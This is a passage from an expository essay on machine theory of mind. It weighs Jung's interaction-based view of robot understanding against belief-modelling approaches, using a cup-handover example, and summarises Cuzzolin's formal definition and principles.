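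Suppose H holds out the cup to R. H may be handing it over, asking for a refill or showing R a crack. R moves its gripper towards the cup. If H lets go, it was a handover, and if H pulls back, R tries something else. Jung wants robots to learn to keep such exchanges going and repair them when they go wrong, and to treat each action as a hypothesis about what is happening. The false-belief task, in which a child watches a story from outside, leaves out such exchanges.

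The best reply is that R sometimes has no interaction from which to learn what H believes, as when R moves the cup while H is away. R could wait for H to open the cupboard and then help, which does little harm when the object is a cup. But if R had moved H's medicine, or swapped two similar bottles, waiting for a mistake could be dangerous, so R would have to know beforehand that H missed the change.

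Jung's examples of systems that do without mental states are also weaker than they appear. One is a 2016 system by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues that lets self-driving cars anticipate how other drivers will react. But it models each driver as a planner with a reward function learned from behaviour, which is an inference about what the driver wants. Another is language models, which Jung says produce sensible responses just by predicting what comes next. But studies described earlier found representations of characters' beliefs inside such models, and altering those representations changed the models' answers. Treating an action as a hypothesis also requires some representation of the alternatives. For the outstretched cup, R could assign probabilities to a handover, a refill and a crack, and update them when H responds.

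Jung accepts that theory of mind is useful in robotics and that existing participatory systems handle only specific tasks, such as changing lanes or passing an object. The objection is strongest when H has not yet formed an intention for R to infer. H may hold out the cup and decide what R should do with it only when R reaches for it. A model that gives H a fixed goal from the start will misdescribe that exchange, however well it updates its probabilities.

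### A definition broad enough for all of them

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, tries to define what all such systems have in common. An observer learns a function f that assigns a model to each class of agents, and each model m takes an environment and returns *insights* about an agent in it:

$$f:2^{\mathcal A}\to\mathcal M,\qquad m:\mathcal E\to\mathcal O.$$

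Here $\mathcal A$ is the set of agents, $\mathcal M$ the set of models, $\mathcal E$ the set of environments and $\mathcal O$ the set of possible insights. A class can contain a single person, so R can start with a model of people in general and later learn a model of H in particular. The function f changes as the observer gains experience. Insights can include actions, intentions and emotions, and Cuzzolin deliberately leaves their mathematical form open.

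This lets the definition cover Bayesian models, game theory and language models, but it excludes very little. Even a function that predicts that everyone will look where the cup really is would fit, because it has the right kind of input and output. Cuzzolin allows the input to include a history, which the moved cup example requires because the present state of the kitchen isn't enough to predict H. Gurney and Marsella instead build their theory around what a person has encountered, and derive the person's beliefs from that.

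Cuzzolin adds eight principles, which address some of the gaps better than others. One requires several kinds of insight, such as insight into emotional states, so a system that predicts only where H will look doesn't satisfy it. Under another, the observer starts by using its own reasoning to simulate others. R can factor 8,633 instantly, so it would expect H to open the lock at once until it learned otherwise from experience. The environment is also the one the observer perceives, and it can expand as R learns new concepts, but the definition doesn't specify how to represent a concept that R has and H lacks.

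The principles also require learning through interaction and actively seeking evidence. In Cuzzolin's example, a friend taps nervously on the table, and the observer asks questions to find out whether the friend is bored or worried. Jung would welcome the questions. But Cuzzolin uses them to uncover an existing state of mind, whereas for Jung the exchange itself may settle what the tapping means.
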